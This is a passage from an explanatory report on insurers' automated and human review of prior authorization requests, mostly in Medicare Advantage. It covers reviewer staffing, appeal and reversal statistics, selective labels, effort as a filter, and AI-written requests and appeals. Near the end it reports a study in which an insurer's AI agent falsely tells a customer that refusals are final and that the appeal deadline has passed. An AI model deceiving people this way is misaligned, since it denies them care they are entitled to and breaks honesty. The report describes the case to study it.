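A reviewer should form a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation, for example by reading the file and recording a provisional decision. This limits automation bias and makes any disagreement visible, but it also gives up much of the time the software was supposed to save. An institution could lose less time by doing this only for a random sample of cases.

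Doctors may be able to guess the software's recommendation even when it is hidden. If the software approves the easy cases and sends only doubtful ones to a doctor, the doctor knows that it did not approve any case that arrives. Mixing in some requests that the software would have approved makes its recommendation harder to guess.

Reviewers also need enough time. If n cases arrive each month, each takes t hours, and a reviewer has H hours a month for reading files, the institution needs nt / H reviewers. Cigna's 300,000 refusals in two months come to 150,000 a month. The table is based on an assumed 120 hours of review time per doctor per month.

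| Time per case | Hours needed per month | Doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 83 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 2,500 | 21 |
| 10 minutes | 25,000 | 209 |

If each doctor costs $300,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, 209 doctors would cost about $63 million, or $35 per case. That is well below the $135 Cigna expected to save on each refused nerve test, so the doctors' time alone would not make careful review unaffordable. Paying nurses and obtaining records would add to the cost. If the total exceeded the savings, Cigna could go back to paying the claims without review.

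Ten minutes of review might be enough for a vitamin D test but far too little for a nursing-home patient with 300 pages of records, which would take five hours to read at a minute a page. A sensible standard would therefore vary with the complexity of the case, and an institution could check whether reviewers meet it by comparing the time they spend on each file with the file's length.

Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the algorithm without endangering their jobs. A target tied to the algorithm's output, like naviHealth's, penalizes reviewers for the disagreement that review is supposed to allow. Unequal paperwork can have a similar effect. If a reviewer has to write a page to approve more care but can refuse it with one click, many borderline patients will probably be refused. Requiring the same explanation for both decisions would remove this bias.

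The reviewer's expertise should match the case, since a retired pediatrician may know little about recovery from a stroke. Even a specialist needs the relevant facts, which may mean reading the full record or calling the patient's doctor. The hotline workers in Allegheny County were useful partly because they had information the software lacked.

Institutions should record how often each reviewer overrides the software, and in which direction. The rate is hard to interpret alone, because a reviewer who almost never disagrees may be inattentive or may be working with excellent software. Planting some cases with recommendations known to be wrong can help distinguish the two. If a reviewer catches only 2 of 100 planted errors, the low override rate is probably not a sign of good software. But managers should not set a quota for overrides, because reviewers could meet it by reversing decisions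 at random.

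## What appeals correct and what they miss

When a human reviewer misses a wrongful refusal, an appeal is usually the patient's only remedy. Most appeals in Medicare Advantage succeed, but patients and doctors contest only about one refusal in nine, and the rest mostly go unchecked.

### The five stages of a Medicare Advantage appeal

A patient who disputes a refusal appeals first to the insurer and can go as far as federal court. CMS's *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart* gives the stages and conditions.

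| Stage | Who decides | How a case gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The insurer, in a "reconsideration" | The patient or doctor appeals within 60 days |
| 2 | An independent reviewer | The insurer must forward any refusal it upholds |
| 3 | An administrative law judge | The patient files within 60 days, with at least $200 at stake |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | The patient files within 60 days |
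| 5 | A federal court | The patient files within 60 days, with at least $1,960 at stake |

If the patient has not yet had the treatment, the insurer and the independent reviewer each have 30 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases. The Appeals Council has no statutory deadline. The minimum dollar amounts for appeals rarely matter for a nursing stay, but a dispute over a $350 blood test could reach the judge and be too small to go to court.

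The second stage is unusual because the patient doesn't have to ask for it. Medicare hires the independent reviewer, which uses its own doctors to judge medical necessity, according to HHS's *Level 2 Appeals*. But if the insurer dismisses an appeal instead of deciding it, the patient must request outside review, as CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* explains.

Carol Clemens's appeal took a separate, faster route straight to an outside reviewer, because her insurer was ending care that had already begun.

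Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces do not automatically send upheld refusals to outside medical review. Patients have to request it after their insurer rejects their appeal, and many probably give up. In Medicare Advantage, only 11.5% of refusals lead to a first appeal. If the same share of patients requested outside review, the reviewers would see about 12 of every 100 refusals that an insurer upheld.

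### Two sets of figures

The most complete figures come from reports that Medicare Advantage insurers file with CMS. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7% of the total. A partial refusal might allow 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. That makes roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million refusals.

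A federal rule also required insurers in several markets to post their 2025 prior authorization figures on their websites by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures from the largest insurers.

| Market, 2025 | Standard requests refused | Appealed refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
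| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace plans | 18% | 43% |

The higher refusal rate and lower reversal rate in the 2025 Medicare Advantage figures don't necessarily mean that insurers became much stricter in a year, because the 2024 and 2025 datasets measure different things. The 2024 figures cover all requests to all insurers. The 2025 figures cover six large insurers with 69% of members, and they leave out urgent requests, which insurers refused slightly less often.

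KFF also weighted each plan's 2025 rate by its number of members when averaging, whereas the 2024 rate divides all refusals by all requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and refused 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and refused 4.2%. If the two had the same number of members, their combined refusal rate would be 6.4% by the 2024 method but 8.5% by the 2025 method. Both refused about 13 requests per 100 members, so a patient's risk of a refusal was nearly the same despite the threefold gap in refusal rates.

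Weighting affects overturn rates too. Kaiser Permanente reversed only 51% of appealed refusals in 2024, but its members appealed just 1.6% of refusals, so its results hardly affected the overall rate. In 2025 it reversed 40%, and its rate counted in proportion to its membership. The 2025 overturn rates also cover only standard requests, and some insurers may have included outside reviews and others not, because CMS apparently clarified the point only in early 2026. Some of the change may still be real, because UnitedHealth's own refusal rate rose from 12.8% to 17% for standard requests, which differences between insurers cannot explain.

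Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage but only 54% in its marketplace plans. Medicare Advantage's automatic outside review could partly explain the gap, because it gives insurers a reason to look harder at the first appeal. But UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid managed care without automatic outside review, so other things must matter too. Patients and services differ between markets, and insurers do not have to publish the number of appeals behind each percentage.

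### The inspector general's reports

In June 2026 the US health department's inspector general published two reports on care after a hospital stay. They cover requests made in June 2024 to 19 insurers that together had 86% of Medicare Advantage members.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers prior authorization requests for care in skilled nursing facilities. Insurers received about 109,400 requests and refused about 13,500, or 12%, according to a MedPage Today article, *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026). Patients and providers appealed 2,445 refusals, and the insurers reversed 2,313, or 95%. Refusal rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. For-profit plans refused 13% of requests and nonprofit plans 8%, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare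 Advantage*, a statement from LeadingAge, a trade body for nonprofit providers of care for older people.

naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers' own staff and 9% for other contractors, so it issued more than half of all the refusals. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's refusals that patients appealed.

The problem seems to lie in first reviews across the industry, not only in one company's software. UnitedHealth's plans received 42% of the appeals and reversed the denial in 99.7% of them, and the other insurers together reversed about 91%. LeadingAge blames naviHealth's algorithm, but UnitedHealth says naviHealth's coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admission requests a year earlier.

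The insurers refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. Some told the inspector general that these residents could return to their homes and receive occasional nursing visits or outpatient therapy. Others said that severely impaired residents might be unable to "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy. Either could be true of a particular patient, but residents with severe dementia are among the people least able to appeal, so a blanket assumption about them could go unchallenged for years.

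HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the more expensive facilities. MedCity News (2026) reported that CVS refused 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, while the other insurers refused 42%. The gap was smaller for inpatient rehabilitation, where the three refused between 51% and 66% of requests and the others refused 41%.

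Insurers also differed widely in how often they reversed refusals on appeal. Humana reversed 14% of appealed rehabilitation refusals, while Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan reversed 86%. All insurers must follow the same Medicare coverage rules. Their patients may differ, but a sixfold gap suggests that reversal rates depend heavily on how each insurer handles appeals.

Insurers' trade groups objected that many refusals result from faulty paperwork, that care after a hospital stay is notoriously wasteful and that plans have since dropped millions of authorization requirements. Healthcare Dive reported that the inspector general's office acknowledged it cannot tell from its data which refusals were inappropriate. The office plans to examine a sample of case files. It recommended that CMS collect data on individual requests and investigate why so many refusals are overturned on appeal. CMS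 neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations.

### Refusals that nobody tests

An appeal provides some information about the refusal the patient contested but almost none about other refusals. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, in which the correctness of a decision becomes known only for a non-random subset of cases.

Of every 1,000 requests for a nursing facility, insurers refuse about 120. Patients appeal about 22 of those refusals and win 21 appeals. The other 98 refusals are never tested. Suppose for now that every reversal marks an error and every upheld refusal was right. If a is the share of refusals that patients appeal, r the share of appeals they win and u the unknown share of unappealed refusals that were wrong, then the wrongful share of all refusals is

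ar + (1 − a)u.

Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, the formula gives only a lowest and a highest value for each kind of care:

| Type of care | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Lowest wrongful share | Highest wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
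| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |

Appeals show that at least 17% of nursing refusals and at least 13% of refusals of long-term hospital care were wrong. Overturn rates alone greatly exaggerate this difference because they count only the refusals that patients appeal, and patients appeal a larger share of the hospital refusals.

Narrowing the range would require knowing how strongly a wrongful refusal predicts an appeal. The table below shows three possibilities that all fit the nursing-facility counts exactly.

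| Wrongful share of all refusals | Wrongful refusals appealed | Justified refusals appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 1% |
| 50% | 34% | 2% |
| 95% | 18% | 20% |

The last row is correct only if people appeal justified refusals about as often as wrongful ones. That is hard to believe, because doctors and hospital staff who help with appeals will usually choose cases they expect to win. The first row is also doubtful, since it is correct only if nearly everyone with a good case appeals, including people who are seriously ill or have nobody to help them. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the appeals data are not enough to determine where.

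Expert review of case files avoids this problem. But the inspector general's experts, who judged 13% of refusals wrongful in 2022, looked at refusals of all kinds of services. Their study therefore doesn't establish the rate for nursing stays, where even the lowest estimate is now 17%.

UnitedHealth's recent review of its own coverage policies found minor problems in how UnitedHealthcare develops them but did not evaluate how the company applies them, according to *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). The review therefore does not show how often UnitedHealthcare's refusals are wrong.

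### Why insurers reverse themselves

The lower ends of these ranges depend on the assumption that a reversal means the original refusal was wrong. But insurers also reverse refusals because the doctor has sent a missing document, or because they would rather pay than defend the case before an outside reviewer.

If a hospital forgot to send the therapist's notes, the insurer's reviewer may have decided correctly based on the available file, but the refusal still wronged the patient, who was entitled to the care. The remedy is for the insurer to ask for the notes before refusing. Retraining the reviewer or the model would achieve little.

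The wish to avoid outside review is harder to measure. A ruling against the insurer lowers its quality rating, so conceding can be cheaper even when the insurer believes it was right. Let c be the cost of the care, d the cost of defending the refusal, π the probability that the outside reviewer sides with the patient and q the damage to the insurer's rating from one loss. Reversing costs c, while defending costs d + π(c + q) on average. The insurer saves money by reversing if

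q > ((1 − π)c − d) / π.

If a nursing stay costs $16,000 and defending the refusal costs $500, an insurer with a 50% chance of losing should concede when a loss would do more than $15,000 of damage to its rating. With a 10% chance of losing, it should concede only when the damage would exceed $139,000. So the threat of outside review mostly leads insurers to abandon weak or doubtful refusals, unless a single loss is extremely expensive.

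The same formula may help explain why insurers fight harder over stays in long-term care hospitals. If a stay costs $43,000 and the insurer has a 50% chance of losing, conceding saves it money only if a loss costs more than $42,000. A low overturn rate for expensive care could therefore reflect the price of the care as well as better first decisions.

Even so, neither missing documents nor outside review easily explains why UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of appealed refusals, upholding about three out of more than 1,000. Missing documents could explain that rate only if almost every appeal supplied exactly what was missing. The company may instead approve nearly anyone who appeals, in which case the first refusal separates patients by persistence rather than by medical need.

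Emotion can also lead judges to reverse refusals. In *95% of SNF Admit Denials by MA Plans Overturned* (Connole, 2026), Martin Allen, a former executive at the nursing home trade body AHCA/NCAL, says judges often overturn refusals in traditional Medicare too, partly because "a little bit of emotion" enters the hearings.

### Learning from silence

An insurer that retrains its software on appeals may record every uncontested refusal as correct, taking the lack of an appeal as proof.

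In a hypothetical case, an insurer refuses care to 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 500 patients in each group were entitled to it. Most patients in the first group have relatives who help with paperwork, and 40% of the 500 appeal. In the second group, only 5% of the 500 appeal. If all these appeals succeed and nobody else appeals, the insurer records 200 mistakes in the first group and 25 in the second.

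The software would learn an error rate for refusals of 20% in the first group and 2.5% in the second, although the true rate is 50% in both. If the insurer then set it to approve similar patients wherever the recorded error rate is above 10%, it would approve everyone in the first group and refuse everyone in the second. Successful appeals would fall from 225 to 25, which would look like a large improvement. Yet the software would still make 1,000 mistakes, with 500 wrongful refusals in the second group and 500 wrongful approvals in the first.

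Further retraining would not fix this, because the second group would still produce few appeals. A model could also learn a bias tied to something less obvious than age or race, such as a hospital that never helps patients appeal or a writing style typical of overworked doctors.

A more careful developer would label unappealed refusals as unknown. The developer could also count each successful appeal more heavily in groups that rarely appeal. In this example, counting each of the 25 as 20 cases gives the correct total of 500. But that works only because the example specifies how many wrongly refused patients do not appeal. Real insurers do not know this, though they could find out by having experts review a random sample of refusals.

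A model trained on appeal reversals can learn the wrong lessons. If an insurer protects its rating by reversing justified refusals, the model learns to approve patients who don't qualify. If the insurer reversed a refusal after a missing document arrived, the model may wrongly learn that the original, incomplete file was sufficient. The training data should therefore record why the insurer reversed each refusal.

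### Why few people appeal

Patients appeal refusals of nursing care least often but win those appeals most often, 95% of the time. They appeal 36% of refusals of long-term hospital care, and usually lose. The odds of winning evidently do not determine whether patients appeal. Patients may not know the odds, and more money is at stake in a hospital stay.

The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* describes what callers tell the nonprofit's helpline. Nearly a third of its calls last year involved questions about denials. Some callers could not understand the insurer's letters or did not know how to begin. Others could not wait for an answer or were dealing with several refusals at once. Callers have already sought help, so their accounts may understate the difficulties of people who never call.

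Appeals also depend on doctors' willingness to take part. In 2024, the share of refusals appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser Permanente to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements informally or may be reluctant to challenge Kaiser. These explanations have very different implications for patients, and it is impossible to tell from an appeal rate which is correct.

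Some people have good reasons not to appeal. An insurer that refuses a nursing stay may offer nursing visits at home, which some patients prefer. Others may accept that the refusal was correct. But the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appeal rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, which suggests that at least some of the people who did not appeal in earlier years disagreed with the refusal.

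### What a successful appeal costs

Patients who appealed a refusal of nursing care waited about six days on average for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more. Most waited in hospital, occupying beds that other patients could use. Healthcare Dive notes that longer hospital stays raise the risk of infection, and that studies suggest waiting for rehabilitation can leave patients needing more care later.

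At six days each, the 2,313 successful appeals in June 2024 add up to almost 14,000 days of waiting for care that insurers eventually agreed to cover. Some of that time would have passed anyway while hospitals arranged transfers, but the total doesn't include patients who gave up.

Winning an appeal also may not end the dispute. LeadingAge says that nursing facilities submit an average of two to four further requests during a stay to extend coverage. Nobody publishes the refusal rate for these requests. If it were also 12%, and each decision were independent, a patient who needed three extensions would have about a 32% chance of at least one refusal.

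Delay can make an appeal pointless. A stroke patient who waits ten days in the hospital for a decision may miss therapy during the weeks when it helps most. A less seriously ill patient may recover enough to go home, so the insurer avoids paying for the denied care by waiting. Overturn rates don't capture either outcome because they count a reversal on the tenth day the same as one on the first.

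### When AI handles the appeal

An appeal is useful mainly because someone else looks at the case. AI can weaken this protection if the same software, or software that makes similar mistakes, reads the file again.

Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of qualified patients because it misses the decisive fact in their records. If all of them appeal and the second reader has an independent 10% chance of missing it, 1% of qualified patients are still refused. If the second reader is the same model and repeats its mistake 80% of the time, 8% are still refused, even though the first reading was equally accurate. An insurer and an outside reviewer could have the same problem if they buy different products built on one language model.

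Medicare's WISeR pilot comes close to this arrangement, because a resubmitted request goes back to the company that refused it. New evidence can change the result, but a different reviewer sees the case only if the patient has the treatment anyway and someone appeals the denied claim.

When a model only summarizes the file or drafts the decision, a person still decides, but the model can influence what that person notices. Testers in the Home Office's 2025 asylum trial discarded 9% of the summaries as faulty. An appeal reviewer who relied on a summary that bad might never learn that it left out a patient's falls. A polished draft explaining why the refusal was correct could be even worse, because people tend to defer to automated output (automation bias).

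Insurers may also become more interested in automating their review of appeals as more people file them. At the current 18% appeal rate for nursing refusals, software that cut patients' success rate on appeal from 95% to 70% would save an insurer about $720 per refusal. If half of refused patients appealed, perhaps with help from AI tools that write appeals, it would save $2,000 per refusal.

The same technology could spare patients much of the wait if insurers used it differently. An insurer that reverses 95% of nursing refusals on appeal could have software approve the clearest cases within minutes and send the rest to a doctor who had no part in the first decision. Approving 80% of the 2,445 appeals this way would have spared patients up to 11,700 days of waiting in June 2024. Software capable of this could also have approved many of the requests when they were first submitted.

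The figures insurers must publish do not separate appeals decided using AI from those decided without it, so AI's effect on appeals is still unclear. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or deny using AI.

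## How patients, doctors and claimants respond to the gate

Most people do not appeal when an insurer refuses them, and others drop out before they get a decision. Those who carry on may learn to describe their problem in ways that improve their chances with the gatekeeper. Doctors increasingly use AI to write their requests and appeals.

### Effort as a filter

In economics, an ordeal is a burden that people must bear to get a benefit and that does nobody any direct good. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from healthcare. Ordeals can still be useful when an agency can't observe who needs its help, as Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. If the ordeal reduces each person's well-being by 11 units, only the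 first will apply, and the agency doesn't have to examine either.

Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a girl with viral encephalitis whom Medicaid would cover only in hospital, although she preferred to be at home. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. They did not object to the exception, but argued that the rule might still work well on average, because most patients in great need would rather be in hospital anyway and so lose nothing under the rule.

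That reasoning holds only if the burden falls much more heavily on people who don't need the service. Suppose instead that getting through an automated phone line takes a healthy caller 5 units of effort and a caller recovering from a stroke 110. The healthy caller, who would gain 10, gets through, while the stroke patient, who would gain 100, hangs up. People also have to expect the effort to be worthwhile. Someone who would gain 100 but expects only a one-in-ten chance of approval will not put in 11 units of effort.

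### When Social Security offices closed

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested how the effort of applying affects applications for US disability benefits. They studied 118 closings of Social Security field offices, which help people apply but do not make the medical decisions. A closing therefore made applying harder without changing the medical standard. They compared changes after a closing in areas that lost their nearest office with changes over the same period in areas that would lose theirs several years later.

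Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10% (3.3 per zip code each quarter), and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16% (2.6). These figures imply that about half of applicants were successful before the closings, but that nearly four in five of the lost applications would have succeeded. Some of the lost approvals may have come from people who still applied but made a weaker case without help. Either way, the extra effort kept out many people who met the agency's standard. The drop was largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

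The added burden was modest. Driving to the next office took about 10 minutes longer, and average walk-in waits rose by 4.8 minutes. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at neighboring offices, only 4% to distance, and the rest to other burdens of switching offices. Congestion also affects people who phone, so an automated agent could bring some applicants back if it shortens the queue, or drive more away if it makes them call repeatedly.

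Other experiments have found that requiring more effort from applicants can improve targeting. Deshpande and Li cite one from Indonesia, where requiring households to apply for welfare in person screened out richer families. In another, help with applying for US food stamps brought in people who were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits than existing recipients. Disability applications may differ because they require medical records and complicated forms, which an applicant's condition can make harder to handle. How the closings are judged also depends on whom the program is for. Under the government's standard, they cost society about five times as much as they saved, but if only the most severely disabled people deserved benefits, the closings would have done more good than harm.

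Evidence on patients who give up during prior authorization is weaker. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by the AMA, the American doctors' association, 79% reported that patients abandon treatment because of authorization problems, and 26% reported that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event. These percentages count doctors, so they are a poor measure of how many patients give up. HealthLeaders reported the breakdown from an earlier AMA survey, in which 3% of doctors said that patients always abandon treatment, 24% often and 55% sometimes. Doctors complete about 40 authorizations a week, or some 2,000 a year, so a doctor who saw ten patients give up in that time could truthfully answer "sometimes" when only 0.5% of requests ended that way. The AMA also campaigns against prior authorization. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, the study of Medicare drug plans, is better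 evidence because it tracked prescriptions. It found that about half of the patients deterred from a restricted drug took no related drug.

### Why the same bot is harder for some people

An average error rate can hide how much harder a system is for some people to use. Britain's benefits ministry reports 97% success in recognizing speech on its phone line. Suppose, for illustration, that such a system understands 99% of answers from nine callers in ten but only 79% from the rest, who have slurred speech or unfamiliar accents. The average is 97%. If a call requires five answers, 95% of the first group would finish without an error, compared with 31% of the second.

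A person describing chest pain in a second language may choose simpler, milder words and seem less ill, even when the software transcribes every word correctly. Identity checks can block people who have moved or changed their name, people without a camera phone, and a daughter calling on behalf of a father with dementia. A time limit hurts anyone who types slowly, uses a screen reader or has to look for a document. If a 40-question form closes after 30 minutes, a person who needs a minute for each question will lose their answers.

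Archer, Kessler and colleagues interviewed 21 patients and 20 practitioners around Bristol, England, about online forms for contacting a family doctor (*The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*, 2026). One woman in her seventies waited four days for a reply before realizing that she had never pressed the final button. A younger patient phoned her practice for help with her mental health, and staff told her to submit another form. Practitioners in a poor area thought that people who could not read well or spoke little English were probably missing out.

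Other patients found the forms easier than a phone call. They could write at night, take their time and avoid discussing depression where colleagues could hear. Because the forms suit only some patients, much of the harm comes from making them compulsory. Archer and colleagues conclude that practices should not require them as a first step. Their 2023 interviews were mostly with people who had used the forms, so they probably understate the difficulties of those who can't.

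### Learning what passes

Patients start preparing their case before they reach a gate. *How do primary care consultation dynamics affect the timeliness of cancer diagnosis*, another British interview study, describes people first deciding whether a symptom is serious enough to bother the doctor, then working out how to present it to whoever sorts the requests. This preparation isn't dishonest, and it can improve the decision, as when a doctor learns that an insurer wants to know which drugs a patient has already tried and starts listing them.

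One of the Bristol patients said she had to "bend" the online form to make it work, and that saying she was having a hard time seemed to get her an appointment. Practitioners said that some patients exaggerate to be seen sooner. The Bristol patient may well have needed the appointment, in which case she was correcting an error by the form. But once many people know which answers get an appointment, the practice learns much less from those answers.

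Suppose 1,000 people contact a practice, 100 of them urgently ill. At first, 90 of the urgent patients and 45 of the others report a certain warning sign, and the practice has 135 urgent appointments. Everyone who reports the sign gets one, and two thirds of them are urgently ill. Then patients learn that reporting the sign gets them an appointment, and the number of non-urgent patients who report it rises from 45 to 270. Now 360 people compete for the 135 appointments, and only a quarter of them are urgently ill. If the practice cannot tell them apart, about 34 of the 90 urgent patients will get an appointment. The practice could demand a second warning sign, but this would shut out honest patients who have only one, and it would help only until others learn to report the second sign as well.

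A model trained on old requests has the same problem, because it learned what a phrase meant before people had a reason to use it. Using the model then changes the data it was built to predict, which researchers call performative prediction. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) connects this idea to a much older literature on how hospitals adapt to payment rules.

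Software can speed up this learning. Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates the chance that an insurer will deny a claim, then recalculates it after hypothetical changes (*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*). They trained it on about 79,000 synthetic claims and tested it on about 20,000 others. They tested legitimate changes, such as getting approval before treatment or avoiding processing delays. However, the same method could find which descriptions of a patient pass most often, whether or not they are the most accurate.

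Honest doctors can lose income when insurers respond to AI-assisted billing. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of insurers, hospitals, developers and officials, describes one hospital system that adopted an AI scribe, which listens to visits and writes the notes. Established patients' visits billed at the two most complex levels then rose by 5% and 7%, bringing in about $1,000 more per clinician each month. The increase may just reflect more complete notes. Some insurers have nevertheless begun cutting payments for complex visits across the board, in some cases after comparing doctors with their peers. A rural doctor who still writes notes by hand could therefore be paid less because billing rose elsewhere. PHTI warns of this, but nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

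### Requests and appeals written by AI

Doctors and their staff spend about 13 hours a week on prior authorization, according to the AMA survey, or roughly 20 minutes per request. AI tools can collect the relevant facts from a patient's record, draft the argument for medical necessity and check that nothing is missing. They can also identify the refusals most likely to be overturned and draft the appeals, according to *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026).

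Awan and Raza's *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (March 2026) evaluated 135 letters written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 45 invented cases from five specialties. The models received each patient's history but not the insurer's criteria, so they had to infer the likely grounds for refusal. Their average scores ranged from 11.7 to 12.0 on a 12-point scale covering medical accuracy, argument and structure. The letters were weakest when the insurer required proof that cheaper treatments had failed. GPT-4o fully addressed this requirement in only 8 of 16 such cases, compared with 15 for Claude and 14 for Gemini.

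The letters were much worse on paperwork. Billing codes, which many insurers need to process a request, appeared in none of GPT-4o's letters and about half of the others. Only Claude's letters included how long the approval should last, and only 12 of its 45 did. An insurer could refuse a request that lacked this information without disputing the medical argument. These gaps should be easy to fill, because doctors' computer systems already hold most of the missing information.

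Awan and Raza found no invented medical facts, but they checked only five letters in detail, and the models worked from complete histories. Real records have gaps that a model might fill with guesses. Awan and Raza also did not send the letters to an insurer, so their test cannot show whether AI-written requests succeed more often. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) notes that some reviewers of appeals barely consider the letters, so a persuasive letter may matter less than its author hopes.

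Handling a whole case is harder than writing a letter. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 75 simulated tasks, including preparing requests for doctors and reviewing them for insurers. The best agent completed 28% of the tasks overall. The top score was 29% on the doctors' side and 41% on the insurers' side. When AI handled both sides of a request from start to finish, even the best authorization agents never succeeded. The scoring was strict, since one faulty document could fail an otherwise correct case. Developers have since released stronger models, so current agents would probably do better.

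Independent data on success rates outside such tests are scarce. PHTI cites a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic in which Optum Rx, UnitedHealth's drug-benefit company, reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. These are the company's own figures, and the tool links doctors to the payer rather than helping them dispute its decisions.

### Cheap requests and cheap refusals

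If AI makes both requests and refusals cheaper, each side has less reason to limit them. A practice will appeal when its chance of winning, multiplied by what a win is worth, exceeds the cost of appealing. If a win is worth $200 and an appeal takes $50 of staff time, the practice appeals only when its chance is above 25%. If AI cuts the cost to $2, any chance above 1% is enough. The insurer then receives many more weak appeals and has a reason to let software reject them.

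Participants in PHTI's workshop reported "bot wars", in which automated messages go back and forth over a single request. One healthcare provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions". PHTI puts the cost of each round at $40–$50 for the insurer and $20–$30 for the provider, or about $70 together. If AI halved that but a typical request went through three rounds instead of one, the total would rise to $105. Both sides could still profit from their own software, because the provider wins more payments and the insurer avoids more. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) makes this argument and calls the result an "automation arms race".

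The extra rounds may not improve the decision, because neither program examines the patient. If a woman's record does not mention that she keeps falling, five exchanges about it may never reveal the falls. Mello and colleagues identify another problem with tools that predict which appeals will succeed. These tools learn from the insurer's past behavior, so if an insurer has always rejected appeals over a certain treatment, the software will advise doctors against appealing. Doctors would then be less likely to challenge the insurer's refusals, even wrong ones.

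The available figures do not establish how far this has gone, and none of them separates requests written by AI from the rest. Medicare Advantage insurers made 49.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and nearly 53 million in 2024, according to the American Hospital Association's *Health Plan Accountability Update* (2026), but growing membership could explain much of the rise. Insurers have since announced that they eliminated 11% of prior authorizations, or 6.5 million, but hospitals' advisers told HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, that hospitals had seen no reduction.

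### Whether AI restores the balance

More appeals could also benefit patients. Insurers have long had staff, software and experience, while most patients face a refusal for the first time, and when they are ill. If AI led people to appeal 30% of Medicare Advantage refusals instead of 11.5%, there would be about 760,000 more appeals a year, based on the number of refusals in 2024. Even if only 40% of the extra appeals succeeded, half the usual rate, about 300,000 more refusals would be fully or partly overturned. Gains of that size seem to justify some wasted correspondence.

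A patient's own AI could also catch false statements by the insurer's. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a simulated conversation in which a customer wants to appeal a refused MRI scan. The insurer's agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 5, falsely tells the customer first that refusals are final and then that the deadline has passed. The example comes from the paper's "instructed" condition, so it does not show how often an ordinary insurance bot would lie. But a second AI that had read the plan's rules could tell the customer that an appeal was still possible.

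The benefits will depend on who has these tools. PHTI reports that the providers without AI documentation tools tend to be small, rural and independent, and their patients may fall further behind. But small practices also have the fewest staff to write appeals, so a cheap drafting tool could help them most. AI could also be most helpful to people who struggle with automated phone lines. An AI agent that calls for a man with slurred speech could remove most of his disadvantage, if the agency's identity check lets it speak for him.

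## Laws on automated denials and on access to a person

Someone who cannot get past a gatekeeper may have a legal right to an individual assessment, a human decision, an explanation, an appeal or a person to talk to, depending on where they live and which service they need. Each right binds only some institutions, and most apply only after a refusal.

### An individual assessment

Members of Medicare Advantage plans have the clearest right to have their cases assessed individually. Since January 1, 2024, a federal rule has required their insurers to base every decision about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, whether or not the insurer uses AI. Carol Clemens received her notice four days before the rule took effect.

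When insurers asked whether they could still use algorithms, CMS answered in February 2024 that software may assist with coverage decisions. But Ziegler reports that an insurer breaks the rule if its tool determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own records. CMS gave the example of a program that predicts how long a patient will stay in a facility. An insurer may not end coverage based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient. It may still use the prediction to schedule reviews, though, and their timing can affect when coverage ends.

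Insurers must also publish any coverage criteria that their software applies, with the supporting evidence, even if the software is proprietary. A doctor can then check whether a criterion is sound. The insurer does not have to publish how it applied the criteria to a particular patient.

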